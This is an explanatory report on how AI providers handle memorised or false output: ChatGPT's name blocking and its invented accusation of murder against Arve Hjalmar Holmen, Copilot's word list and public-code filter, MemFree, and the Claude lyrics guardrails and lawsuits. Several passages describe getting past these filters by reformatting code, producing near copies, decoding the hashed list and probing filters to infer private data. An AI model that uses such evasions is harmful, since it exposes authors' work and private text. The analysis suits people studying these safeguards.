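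The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI's policy lets anyone ask the company to remove personal data or limit access to it. Its privacy policy also lets users request a correction, but CPO Magazine, a data protection publication, notes that the policy includes a warning that "technical complexities" may prevent OpenAI from making one. A model's weights have no field that OpenAI can edit to correct a person's date of birth, as a bank can in a customer database.

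When Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer known for challenging technology companies over privacy, asked ChatGPT for his birthday, it repeatedly gave the wrong date. In April 2024 noyb, the privacy group he founded, complained to Austria's data-protection regulator on behalf of an unnamed public figure, and Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. OpenAI had told him that it could not correct the date. According to CPO Magazine, the company's position was that it would filter or block queries about the person in such cases.

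For Schrems, that would have meant hiding accurate information about a public figure because of one wrong date. It might satisfy a request for erasure, at least in that users would no longer see the data. It seems unlikely to count as rectification, since nobody who asked would receive the right date.

*Machine Unlearning* (2023), an essay on deletion in digital systems, takes a more sympathetic view of blocking. It argues that because a chatbot isn't a database, a provider can make information inaccessible but cannot make it unavailable without shutting down the service. It compares blocking with Google's handling of the right to be forgotten. The underlying information does survive in both cases, but the comparison works less well for scale, because Google removes particular links to pages about a person, whereas ChatGPT's filter stopped every reply that contained the person's name.

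Noyb's second case concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely told him that he had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. In March 2025 he complained to Norway's regulator and demanded that it fine OpenAI, the BBC reports in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

ChatGPT invented the murders, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and genders of his children. The technology site The Decoder writes that nobody knows where ChatGPT got these details. It may have memorised them or guessed some. The true details made the false story more believable, and a filter for memorised text would at best have caught only those details. OpenAI said it was still reviewing the case and working to make its models more accurate.

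TechCrunch (2025) interpreted Holmen's complaint as an attempt to prompt privacy regulators to act; they had been slow on this question. Austria's regulator had passed Schrems's complaint to Ireland's, which was still handling it in March 2025, and a similar complaint in Poland from August 2023 was also undecided. Italy's regulator did fine OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI challenged the fine. That case was mainly about OpenAI's legal basis for training on personal data and what it had told people about this use, so it did not settle whether a provider may block a name instead of correcting an error.

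The rights could also become weaker. In 2026 Ireland, which held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, sent the other member states a proposal, which later leaked. According to noyb's *AI*, the proposal would put AI companies' interest in profit ahead of Europeans' fundamental rights. That is an opponent's description of a draft that governments may change or reject. If they adopted it, someone in Schrems's position could find it harder to insist on a correction, and OpenAI would have less reason to develop anything more precise than a list of names.

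## Public code in GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, developed it with OpenAI, using a model trained on billions of lines of public code. In the US appeals court opinion *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) explains that much of the code on GitHub comes with an open-source licence, which lets other people reuse it on certain conditions, most often that every copy includes the licence with the author's name and copyright notice. A programmer who accepts a memorised function from Copilot may break such a licence without knowing that the function came from somebody else's project.

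Anyone may read public code, so it was less obvious what GitHub should prevent than it is with passwords or home phone numbers, which do harm as soon as the wrong person reads them. Starting in 2021, GitHub blocked particular words, then let customers hide suggestions that match public code, and then began to show them where the matching code comes from.

### The list of 1,170 words

In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that Copilot came with a list of 1,170 hashes. A hash is a code that software computes from text, and the same text always gives the same code. GitHub could therefore check words against the list without shipping a readable collection of slurs. NYU's *Banned* reports that the list filtered both input and output, so a listed word could stop Copilot whether the programmer or the model had written it.

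Hashing hides ordinary words poorly, because anyone who has the list can hash a dictionary and look for matches. It would protect a list of product keys much better, since nobody can try every possible key. According to TechRecipe, a technology site, the researchers identified 1,168 of the 1,170 entries. They published the words in a simple letter-substitution code so that people wouldn't find them through a search engine.

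The list contained offensive terms as well as "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "liberal". It also contained "man", "woman", "race" and "immigration", which a programmer might need for a medical form or a clothing shop. Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

One entry was q_rsqrt, the name of a function from the video game Quake III Arena. The function quickly approximates one divided by the square root of a number. Programmers admire it and have copied it into many other projects. TechRecipe reports that people criticised Copilot on copyright grounds immediately after its release because it completed this function. The timing suggests that GitHub added the name to the list in response.

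Blocking the function's name was a quick way to stop a widely shared demonstration, but it did little to prevent copied code in general. The block would miss the same function under another name, as well as every other function that Copilot had memorised. It could also affect programmers who had written their own version and kept the famous name.

GitHub was already studying more systematically how Copilot repeated its training code. During an internal trial, nearly 300 employees used Copilot in their daily work, and GitHub (2021) searched 453,780 of the Python suggestions they received for sequences of words that appeared in the same order in the training code. Brackets and punctuation marks counted as words. The search could find repeated code that nobody had noticed before.

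### Hiding suggestions that match public code

In June 2022 GitHub gave developers a setting that compared the text of Copilot's suggestions with public code. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), it blocked matching suggestions of 150 or more characters, ignoring spaces and line breaks. Ordinary code reaches 150 characters in about four lines.

The current documentation describes much the same rule. GitHub compares a suggestion and the code around it, in passages of about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories (collections of project files) on its site. Because the comparison includes the surrounding code, a short suggestion can count as a match if it completes a passage that the programmer has partly typed. A few borrowed lines in the middle of original code are less likely to match.

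The filter can cover an author's code even if they have never complained or heard of Copilot. This is very different from how OpenAI blocked names in ChatGPT. But the index leaves out private repositories and anything published outside GitHub. GitHub refreshes it only every few months, so it may also lack new code. If an owner deleted a project before the index was made, the filter may miss functions that Copilot memorised from it.

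A match with public code doesn't prove that Copilot memorised it. GitHub tells users to test the matching by asking for "fizz buzz", a beginner's exercise in which a program counts upwards and replaces certain numbers with words. Copilot should suggest a common solution that also appears in public repositories. The model may have memorised that solution or may have produced the obvious answer to an easy exercise. If blocking is on, the programmer loses the suggestion in both cases.

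GitHub says that typically less than 1% of suggestions match public code. Employees in the 2021 trial each received about 1,150 Python suggestions per week of Copilot use, so even a rate of 0.5% would have meant five or six matches a week. Many of these would probably have been as trivial as fizz buzz.

People who pay for Copilot themselves, or use the free version, can choose whether to allow or block suggestions that match public code. GitHub applies their choice wherever they use Copilot. Members of an organisation that provides Copilot get the organisation's setting and cannot change it in their own accounts. In rare cases, somebody has licences from several enterprises with different policies, and GitHub almost always applies the most restrictive policy.

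Organisations also have a legal reason to block matching public code. Microsoft promises to defend customers in court if they face a copyright claim over an unmodified Copilot suggestion. A Microsoft training module, *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code*, tells administrators that they need the public-code filter to activate this protection. The requirement makes it less likely that Microsoft will have to pay for a lawsuit.

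Microsoft's promise may matter more to a company's lawyers than the filter does, because it moves much of the problem to Microsoft when the filter misses a copy. It also gives companies a reason to use suggestions without editing them, since the promise refers to unmodified suggestions.

### Exact matching and near copies

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues investigated how much memorised text models still output when a filter blocks exact copies, in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). They built a stricter filter than Copilot's, MemFree, and tested it on models with public training data, because GitHub had not published Copilot's training set or its exact matching procedure.

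Copilot's filter, as they understood it, checks a suggestion after the model has written it and discards any match. MemFree intervenes while the model is writing. Each time the model proposes a token, MemFree checks the last ten tokens, including the new one. If they occur in that order in the training data, it sets the new token's probability to zero and the model has to pick another. A model that has written nine tokens of a memorised licence therefore cannot add the tenth, but it can continue with any token that makes a ten-token sequence not found in the training data.

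Ippolito and colleagues used the GPT-Neo models and the test passages from Carlini and colleagues' study of memorisation. To keep the filter small, they included only ten-token sequences that occurred at least ten times in the training data. Stored in a Bloom filter, these sequences took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with about 800 gigabytes for the training data. On one processor core, 10,000 lookups took about 50 milliseconds.

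Each model received the first 50 tokens of a passage and wrote 50 more. Without the MemFree filter, the largest model reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly. With the filter, it reproduced four, all of which occurred fewer than ten times in the training data and so weren't on the filter's list.

The models still produced many near copies. When the filter ruled out a word, a model might misspell it, change the punctuation or write "&" for "and", and then return to the memorised passage. Most outputs needed fewer than five such changes in 50 tokens. Ippolito and colleagues measured the remaining similarity with BLEU, a score that counts the words and short phrases two texts share and reaches 1 when they are identical. With MemFree running, the score stayed at around 0.6 at every model size.

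They counted any passage scoring above 0.75 as memorised, a threshold they chose by reading examples. By this standard, even the unfiltered models had memorised up to twice as many passages as exact matching had found. They warn that the threshold may count too many passages or too few. Many of the closest copies that got past MemFree were just lists of numbers. The test passages also over-represent repeated text, so a score of 0.6 is weak evidence about ordinary use. But the drop in exact copies from thousands to four clearly overstates how much the filter achieved.

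Ippolito and colleagues then tested Copilot with blocking switched on. Copilot stopped when they asked for the Quake function in its usual form. When they wrote the request in a different naming style or layout, Copilot produced the whole function in that style, and the filter did not block it. The function's name had been on the 2021 word list, which might also explain why Copilot stopped at the ordinary request. However, one of the altered requests seems to have kept the name and still succeeded, so the matching filter is the more likely explanation.

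Copilot's suggestions also got past the filter when nobody was trying to disguise them. Given the beginning of a text that is very common online, such as a standard licence, Copilot sometimes continued it with small errors or different capitalisation, and the filter did not block the result. At the time, GitHub described the filter as catching "matches or near matches", which evidently did not include these. The examples show that such failures happen, but not how often. GitHub has changed Copilot's models since 2022, though its documentation still describes the filter as comparing about 150 characters.

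The same weakness would affect filters for prose. In a test with no filter, Ippolito and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-3 the first 100 words of well-known documents. The newer version closely continued 30 of 42 open-source licences when the opening was unchanged, 25 when it was all in lower case, and 13 when it was all in capitals. This shows that a model can reproduce memorised text in a new format, which an exact-match filter would miss.

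How much a near copy matters depends on the material. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so exact matching misses little that matters in phone numbers. But a function with renamed variables runs the same way, and a court might still consider it a copy. Ippolito and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from plagiarism detection, where tools for code already look for copies with renamed or reordered parts. GitHub would have to apply these methods carefully, because programmers who solve the same small problem independently often write nearly the same code. A looser filter would hide more of these common solutions, such as fizz buzz, along with real copies.

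MemFree was already blocking harmless text. Ten tokens are enough for "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" or the full name of an American law. Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers for a range of standard language tests. In two tests on summarising bills and scientific papers, more than 86% of the answers contained at least one sequence on MemFree's list. In a Russian test the figure was 99.6%, because GPT-Neo's vocabulary splits Russian words into many pieces, so ten tokens cover very little text. These are worst cases, since a model could usually give a good answer in other words. A provider could reduce the problem by matching longer sequences or by leaving out sources that it considers free to repeat. Ippolito and colleagues suggest Wikipedia and legal documents as candidates, so even a filter built from the whole training set may depend on somebody's choice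 of what to protect.

Later researchers have adopted the broader idea of copying. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also counts a passage as reproduced when its BLEU score reaches 0.75. The paper's method suppresses a known passage by changing a few of the model's weights instead of filtering its output. On 634 passages that the open model OLMo-7B had reproduced, the method left 24.45% recoverable in at least one of 21 attempts, compared with 32.02% for the closest earlier method. A provider that wanted to keep a particular function out of Copilot would still need a filter for the remaining quarter.

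### What a filter gives away

Outsiders can also study a filter to learn about the material its makers used. The decoded word list is the simplest case. Users can't see a matching filter's index, but they can query the filter as often as they like. If Copilot completes a passage with blocking off and repeatedly withholds it with blocking on, the passage is probably in the index.

This leak is minor for Copilot because the index contains only repositories that were public. It could still confirm that someone once published a piece of code and then took it down, because GitHub says the search may match code that has disappeared since the index was last refreshed.

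The same comparison would be a bigger problem for a filter built from private text. Suppose a company trained a model on customers' documents and used MemFree to stop it from repeating them. An outsider who saw the model replace the obvious last word of a ten-token phrase with a strange one could infer that the phrase was in the documents. False alarms would make the inference uncertain, but Ippolito and colleagues ran their filter with a false-alarm rate of only about 1%. The company might do better to discard the whole reply, or to block some harmless phrases too.

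Outsiders can learn about a filter's design by testing it. GitHub's documentation said that Copilot's filter ignored whitespace, but Ippolito and colleagues found that it let through copies of public code that differed from the original only in spacing. They concluded that the filter probably treated a tab and a row of spaces as different.

### Showing the source instead

Blocking withholds matching code even when its licence would let the programmer use it. By November 2022 GitHub had concluded that blocking "doesn't address all use cases", and it planned to give developers a list of similar code in public repositories that they could sort by licence or date. The following August, GitHub (2023) announced a private beta that showed the repositories where a match appeared and their licences, which it said many developers had asked to see.

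When GitHub made its code referencing feature generally available, it offered customers an alternative to blocking. They could allow all suggestions and receive a notice about any match of 150 characters or more. Other companies' tools can use the same matching service through Microsoft's Azure platform. Code referencing uses the same comparison as blocking, so it has the same gaps. A copied function with new variable names may appear without a reference, and the programmer may take that to mean the code is original.

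How visible a reference is depends on the product:

| Product | When the customer allows matches | When the customer blocks matches |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions in an editor | Copilot adds an entry to a log after the programmer accepts the suggestion | Copilot hides the suggestion |
| Copilot Chat | Copilot puts a link to the matches at the end of its reply | Copilot hides the matching code |
| Cloud agent | Copilot highlights the code in the session log and links to the original | The same, because the agent does not support blocking |

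References for suggestions in an editor are much easier to overlook than the link in Copilot Chat, because the programmer has to look for them. In one family of editors, GitHub directs programmers to open the editor's log file and search for "[Public Code References]". Copilot adds the entry only after the programmer accepts the suggestion, and it doesn't check suggestions that the programmer has altered. Someone who never opens the log will use the matching code just as they would have before the feature existed.

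The cloud agent is a more serious exception. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) states that even if a customer has chosen to block matches, the agent will use the matching code and highlight it in the log. Because the programmer can do something else while the agent works, they are less likely to notice a copied passage than when accepting one suggestion at a time. GitHub may have left out blocking because the agent would need some way to replace code blocked halfway through a task. But a company that turned on blocking to keep public code out of its products now also has to read the agent's logs to find matches.

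A reference doesn't always make clear who should get the credit. In one of GitHub's example log entries, the same fizz buzz code appears in two repositories. One is under the GPL, which generally requires anyone who distributes a program containing the code to release that program under the GPL too. GitHub found no licence for the other. The log does not show which version came first, or whether either owner wrote the code. This matters little for fizz buzz, but if hundreds of projects have copied a function, a programmer using Copilot may have to trace the original author, and some of the copies may carry a licence that the author never chose.

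### Doe v. GitHub

In 2022, anonymous programmers whose code Copilot was trained on brought a proposed class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Miller, they alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without the attribution, copyright notices and licence terms they had published with it, and they gave examples that were "essentially verbatim". They also alleged that exact copying becomes more likely as models grow, which Carlini and colleagues' measurements support.

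Knowing Machines' case summary, *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, reports that Judge Jon Tigar dismissed some of the plaintiffs' claims in May 2023. The main remaining dispute was about section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law. This section forbids removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name or a copyright notice, without permission.

Tigar dismissed that claim too, because the programmers had not shown that Copilot's output was identical to their work. *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* (Sinatra, 2024) reports that in September 2024 he allowed them to appeal immediately. Like an exact-match filter, a legal test that requires identical output would miss a function that Copilot reproduced with new variable names.

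The appeals court ruled against the programmers on 16 September 2026, but for a different reason. Miller writes that Copilot creates a new work that never contained the notice, rather than removing the notice from an existing copy. On that reasoning, the closeness of the match seems to matter little under this part of the law, since even a perfect copy would count as a new work. The court did accept that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to sue. It did not decide a separate "input" theory of liability because they had forfeited it.

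The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision. Mullin (2026), writing for the group in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, says the programmers were trying to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability. The appeal covered only the section 1202(b) claim. Two claims for breach of contract remain, so the companies may still be liable for Copilot's use of the code.

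Code referencing addresses the harm alleged in the lawsuit, which is the missing notice. The 2021 word list mainly protected GitHub from embarrassment, and blocking protects customers from copying by accident. Code referencing is based on the assumption that programmers may want the matching code and are often free to use it if they follow the licence. This suits open-source code, whose authors chose to let others reuse it. It would be unsafe for a live password, because a link to the source would help a stranger find the account it opens.

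Code referencing gives the user the name of a licence and a web address, but GitHub leaves the user to decide what attribution to give or whether to remove the code. Copilot does not add the author's notice to the file, so when matches are allowed, it can still deliver code in the form the programmers complained about. The author gets credit only if the user reads the reference and adds the notice.

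## Song lyrics in Claude

Open-source programmers let others copy their code on certain conditions, so giving credit can be enough. Music publishers sell licences for song lyrics, so a chatbot that reproduces lyrics without a licence costs them money even if it names the songwriter. On 18 October 2023, companies belonging to Universal Music, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over the lyrics to 500 songs (later reduced to 499). Anthropic has since agreed, under a court order, to keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics and extend them to new models.

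### The lyrics in Claude's replies

Gizmodo's *Anthropic Agrees to Stop Claude Chatbot's Ability to Spit Out Lyrics* reports that Claude gave users the lyrics to songs such as Beyoncé's "Halo" when they asked. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers write that Claude generated verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics to all 499 songs in the lawsuit when their investigators asked for them directly. Robert Leonard, a linguistics expert working for the publishers, compared the replies with the lyrics and confirmed the overlap.

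This is strong evidence that Claude had memorised these songs. But the publishers chose which songs to sue over, so it doesn't show how many of their millions of other songs Claude could reproduce.

According to the motion, the investigators also received lyrics they had not asked for, in response to dozens of indirect requests and requests for derivative works (new works based on existing ones). Someone who asks for the words to "Halo" knows they belong to somebody else, but someone who asks Claude to write a song may not realise that part of it comes from an existing one, and could go on to record it.

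Anthropic says that it did not seek out lyrics. PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks AI copyright cases, summarises the company's position that lyrics were a tiny fraction of the text it collected from the internet. The publishers argue that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so that Claude could answer requests for them. Anthropic's intention matters for its legal defence, but Claude could have memorised the songs either way, because many websites carry the same lyrics.

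### Who causes a copy

Under US law, a company directly infringes copyright only if it engages in "volitional conduct", which roughly means that the company itself causes the copying. Anthropic (2024) argued early in the case that the publishers had caused the outputs they complained about, because they had prompted Claude for them. It made a similar argument in April 2026. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), the company holds that the person who writes the prompt is the direct infringer.

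That argument is much more persuasive for direct requests than for indirect ones. The publishers object that it would make users liable for copies "they never requested and could not control". A user who asked for a new song and received an existing one did not choose to copy anything, but Anthropic chose the training data and could have checked the reply.

PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) reports that the publishers also use Anthropic's guardrails as evidence against it, arguing that they show Anthropic controls what Claude writes. If courts accepted this, a provider could weaken its legal position by adding a filter. But Anthropic relies on the guardrails too, arguing that it can't have trained Claude for the purpose of reproducing lyrics when it tries to stop Claude from doing so.

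PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that the publishers say Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued. Anthropic says it had long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them. Both accounts could be mostly true if the early guardrails were weak.

### The agreement of January 2025

In November 2023 the publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would apply while the lawsuit continued. By August 2024 they wanted the judge to make Anthropic keep its existing guardrails and stop using their lyrics to train future models. The two sides reached an agreement on the guardrails, and Judge Eumi Lee approved it on 2 January 2025.

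Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) sets out Anthropic's duties:

- Anthropic must keep the guardrails in its current models and products.
- It must apply guardrails to text input and output in new models and products, in a manner consistent with the existing ones.
- It may change how the guardrails work, as long as the changes do not "materially diminish" their efficacy.

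If lyrics still get through, the publishers can notify Anthropic in writing about all or part of a song, or a derivative work. Anthropic must respond "expeditiously" and investigate, with the publishers' cooperation. It must then explain in detail when and how it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it doesn't intend to. The publishers can also ask the judge to step in quickly.

Anthropic's duty covers all its models and products, so it is much broader than OpenAI's block on certain names, which applied in ChatGPT but not in the API. The notice procedure also covers lyrics that Claude retrieves from a web page, because it depends on the output, not on whether Claude memorised the text.

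However, the agreement sets no standard for how well the guardrails must work, such as a maximum failure rate or a shared test, so the two sides could easily disagree about whether a change had made them materially worse. It also doesn't require Anthropic to publish anything about how the guardrails work, and "expeditiously" sets no specific deadline.

The agreement did not resolve the dispute over training. Universal told Music Business Worldwide that the guardrails were "effectively acknowledging the merits" of the publishers' claims about Claude's outputs. The agreement rules out this interpretation, because both sides accepted that nothing in it was an admission of liability.

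The publishers can use the notice procedure only while the lawsuit is pending. The duty to maintain guardrails has no stated end date, but it may also end with the case because it replaced part of a request for a temporary order.

### Instructions, refusals and filters

The agreement defines guardrails loosely, as measures by which Anthropic "asserts that it seeks to prevent infringing outputs". Its mention of text input and output suggests filters, but the definition could also include refusal training or an instruction in Claude's system prompt.

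These methods would fail in different ways. An instruction in Anthropic's app would not apply when developers use Claude through the API with their own system prompts. Refusal training would still apply there, but a model trained to refuse requests for lyrics may reproduce an existing song when asked to write a new one. An output filter could catch that song if it was on the filter's list.

A written rule with a word limit suits lyrics poorly. A rule against quoting more than 25 words from any source, for example, would allow 2.5% of a 1,000-word news article but could allow the whole chorus of a song, which may be the part people most want. A provider that wants to protect lyrics therefore needs a much lower limit for songs or a complete ban.

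The kinds of output in the lawsuit also differ in how easily an output filter could catch them by comparing replies with a list of lyrics:

| What the user asks for | What the publishers object to | Would the filter catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The words to a particular song | A full or nearly full copy | Yes, if the song is listed |
| Something else, such as a new song | An existing song in the reply | Yes, if the copied passage is long enough |
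| A mixture or rewrite of existing songs | Altered lyrics | Only where enough of the original wording remains |
| Original lyrics | Competition with human songwriters | No, because there is no copied text |

The list would also have to leave out songs that are free to use. Stephen Foster published "Oh! Susanna" in 1848, and anyone may now print its words. A filter that checks for listed songs can let it through, but a model may withhold it if it has learned to refuse all requests for lyrics or has been instructed not to quote songs. The agreement concerns infringing outputs, so it doesn't require Anthropic to block such songs. However, the publishers can send Anthropic a notice if it blocks too little, while the agreement gives nobody a way to complain if it blocks too much.

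### Counting lyrics in ordinary conversations

The publishers' tests show what Claude could reproduce when investigators were looking for lyrics. The two sides looked to Claude's records to find out how often other users received lyrics. OpenAI (2025), which was resisting a similar demand for ChatGPT logs, says Anthropic offered 5 million pairs of prompts and replies without first removing irrelevant ones.

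Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) describes two sets of records from the same six months. One is the random sample of 5 million pairs, and the other is about 15,000 pairs that Anthropic found by searching for titles and lyrics of the songs in the lawsuit. Only the random sample can show how common lyrics were, because the search selected conversations that were likely to involve them.

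Even 5 million pairs may contain few replies with lyrics. Anthropic had argued that a 25% margin of error was "widely accepted for extremely rare events" (Concord Music Group, 2025). If the margin is relative to the estimate and the confidence level is the usual 95%, the sample would need about 60 replies with lyrics, or one in 80,000, to reach that margin.

The publishers disputed the basis for the 25% figure. At a hearing in May 2025, their lawyer said that a paper cited by Anthropic's expert, Olivia Chen, did not exist and that an AI tool had probably made it up (Complete Music Update, 2025). Anthropic's lawyers then said the correct source was a different article. According to the publishers, that article referred to margins of 10% to 50%.

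The random sample could also include the investigators' own conversations. If 60 replies contained lyrics and investigators had prompted 20 of them, excluding those 20 would lower the count by a third. In October 2025 the court ordered the publishers to disclose how many of their prompts were in the sample, how many of those had produced lyrics, and how many had triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed to do so. Anthropic wanted the same numbers for the 15,000 pairs. The publishers refused, arguing that the order didn't cover that set and that figures from an unrepresentative set would be misleading.

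The joint statement describes what each side wanted to count but gives no results, so it can't show how much the guardrails reduced the number of replies with lyrics. In September 2026 Anthropic cited expert analysis that its current guardrails are "extremely effective". PayAuthors reports no failure rate with that claim, which Anthropic made while defending itself in court. The publishers planned to rely on cases in which their investigators had obtained lyrics despite the guardrails. Such cases can prove that the guardrails sometimes fail, but working out how often would also require the number of attempts that produced no lyrics.

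### Why lyrics get special treatment

Songs are short, so a chatbot can easily reproduce an entire song in one reply, and a user who receives it has little reason to look for the lyrics elsewhere. Even a 50-word verse is a sixth of a 300-word song, though it would be a tiny part of a novel. Copying a small share of a long work can still be illegal, and the publishers cite a 1985 US Supreme Court decision about 300 words from a manuscript of more than 200,000.

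The publishers also have an established business licensing lyrics, which Claude could replace. Their licensees include the aggregators LyricFind and Musixmatch, the website Genius, and music services such as Spotify and Apple Music. The aggregators sublicense the lyrics to others, including Google. People use these services to look up lyrics, identify a song from a line they remember and find translations. The publishers say Claude has reproduced their lyrics in response to all three kinds of request. Because they already charge for lyrics, they can more easily argue that each unlicensed copy costs them money.

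This market also means that Anthropic could buy a licence and show the lyrics, as other companies do, instead of blocking them. The publishers say they have already licensed songs for AI training to companies including Udio and Klay Vision. A provider can't do the same for a leaked password, which should stay private regardless of payment.

A few large companies control the rights to a huge number of songs, so they can afford investigators, expert witnesses and years of litigation. An independent songwriter whose lyrics Claude had memorised would find it much harder to pay for these. Anthropic's guardrails may also cover that songwriter's work, since they apply to copyrighted content in general. But under the agreement, only the publishers who sued have the right to report failures, and only for songs they own or control.

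### The rulings and the state of the case

In March 2025 Judge Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics while the case continued. She found the requested order too broad and not necessary to prevent irreparable harm, according to *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. She also dismissed claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by its users, because the publishers had not shown that any users other than their own investigators had infringed. She allowed the publishers to revise these claims, and in October 2025 she let the revised claims proceed. Loeb & Loeb reports that she found the publishers had plausibly alleged that Anthropic knowingly let Claude output lyrics and benefited financially.

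The publishers nevertheless dropped those claims in April 2026, the night before Anthropic filed its main brief, according to the company. To win on Claude's outputs, they now have to show that Anthropic itself infringed their copyrights, which makes the dispute over who causes a copy more important.

Both sides have asked Judge Lee to decide the main questions without a trial. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, she appeared open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she also thought AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might qualify. She had not ruled when PayAuthors reported on the case three days after the hearing.

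She was less receptive at the next hearing, on 30 October. According to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue. Those categories affect what Anthropic has to filter. If mash-ups are fair use, a filter for close copies may be legally enough. If they infringe, Anthropic needs a filter that recognises songs even when Claude has changed some of the words, which is harder and would probably block more original writing.

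The same publishers have brought a second lawsuit against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over more than 20,000 songs. Judge Lee dismissed their claims on 4 November 2026 but let them amend the complaint, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports. Another music company, BMG, sued Anthropic in March 2026 over 493 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide.

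## OpenAI's filter for books and news articles

Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers lets it keep the design of its guardrails private, but OpenAI has described its own safeguards in more detail because it thinks they help its case. Authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for training its models on their work, and on 4 September 2026 it asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial. Its brief against the authors describes four layers of protection against regurgitation, the last of which is an output filter. OpenAI adds in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed the same day against the publishers, that the same practices cover news articles.

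The publishers had given their own account of this work in July, in a motion accusing OpenAI of hiding evidence. Much of that account is redacted, but the two sides' filings still give an unusually good idea of how OpenAI chose the text its filter looks for.

### Four layers of protection

OpenAI removes duplicates from its training data and then uses training settings that discourage memorisation. These include dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that the model cannot rely on any one of them, and weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights so that only recurring patterns have a lasting effect. Developers commonly use both because they help a model handle new text. Removing duplicates helps in a similar way, so OpenAI would have had good reason to take all these measures even if no author had complained.

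The other two layers, refusal training and the output filter, specifically target copying. OpenAI says it kept improving the refusal training throughout 2023 and 2024. It reports success in internal evaluations at refusing requests for copyrighted content, but this is weaker evidence about memorised text that appears when nobody has asked for it.

OpenAI calls the output filter a "fail-safe". The filter checks text as the model generates it, so it could stop a copied passage after a few words. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens after a match. The filter might end the reply, as ChatGPT's name filter did, or make the model choose a different word, as the experimental filter MemFree does.

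OpenAI says it used books from Library Genesis, a pirate library, only for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It trained later models on web pages instead, but it accepts that those websites contain at least some of the authors' books, or parts of them.

OpenAI describes the four layers as "highly effective", citing how rarely text from the authors' books appeared in a sample of ChatGPT conversations. It also writes that the authors have admitted ChatGPT provides neither complete copies nor excerpts of their books. In a brief filed a day later, Class Plaintiffs (2026) contend that the models reproduce their copyrighted material to users. Even if OpenAI is right about the conversations, the sample can't show how much the filter contributed. Copied text may have been rare because the filter often stopped it or because the models seldom began to produce it. A count of how often the filter intervened would help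 to distinguish the two.

It is also unclear which products the filter covers. OpenAI says that the authors' expert used its API and techniques that "do not work in ChatGPT". The expert obtained 1,899 consecutive words of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. If the filter had covered the expert's requests and its list had included that passage, it should have been triggered long before the end.

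### How a Bloom filter works

OpenAI's filter compares replies with a chosen set of sequences from the training data, using a Bloom filter. This is a long row of bits, each of which is 0 or 1, combined with several hash functions. Each hash function turns a piece of text into a number that picks out a position in the row. If the filter works on sequences of ten words, it operates like this:

1. At the start, every bit is 0.
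2. To add a sequence to the list, the software runs it through each hash function and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1. With three hash functions, a sequence might set bits 4, 11 and 29.
3. When the model has written ten words, the software hashes them in the same way and looks at the bits in those positions.
4. If any of the bits is 0, the sequence is not on the list, because adding it would have set all of them to 1. If they are all 1, the software reports a match.
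5. The model writes another word, and the software checks the ten words that now end the reply.

A Bloom filter never misses an exact copy of a listed sequence, but it can wrongly flag an unlisted one because other entries may together have set bits 4, 11 and 29.

Because the row of bits contains no readable text, it is small and fast to check, but it can't show which entry a reply matched. OpenAI would need a separate record to find out whose book or article the entry came from. OpenAI also can't delete an entry by changing its bits back to 0, since other entries may depend on them, so it would have to rebuild the filter to remove a passage.

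The false-alarm rate depends on the number of bits (m), the number of listed sequences (n) and the number of hash functions (k). Adding the whole list involves kn settings of a bit. Each one has a chance of 1 − 1/m of leaving a particular bit alone, so that bit is still 0 at the end with a probability of (1 − 1/m)^(kn), or almost exactly e^(−kn/m). The share of bits that are 1 is therefore about 1 − e^(−kn/m). An unlisted sequence raises a false alarm if all k of its positions contain a 1, which has a probability of:

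p = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

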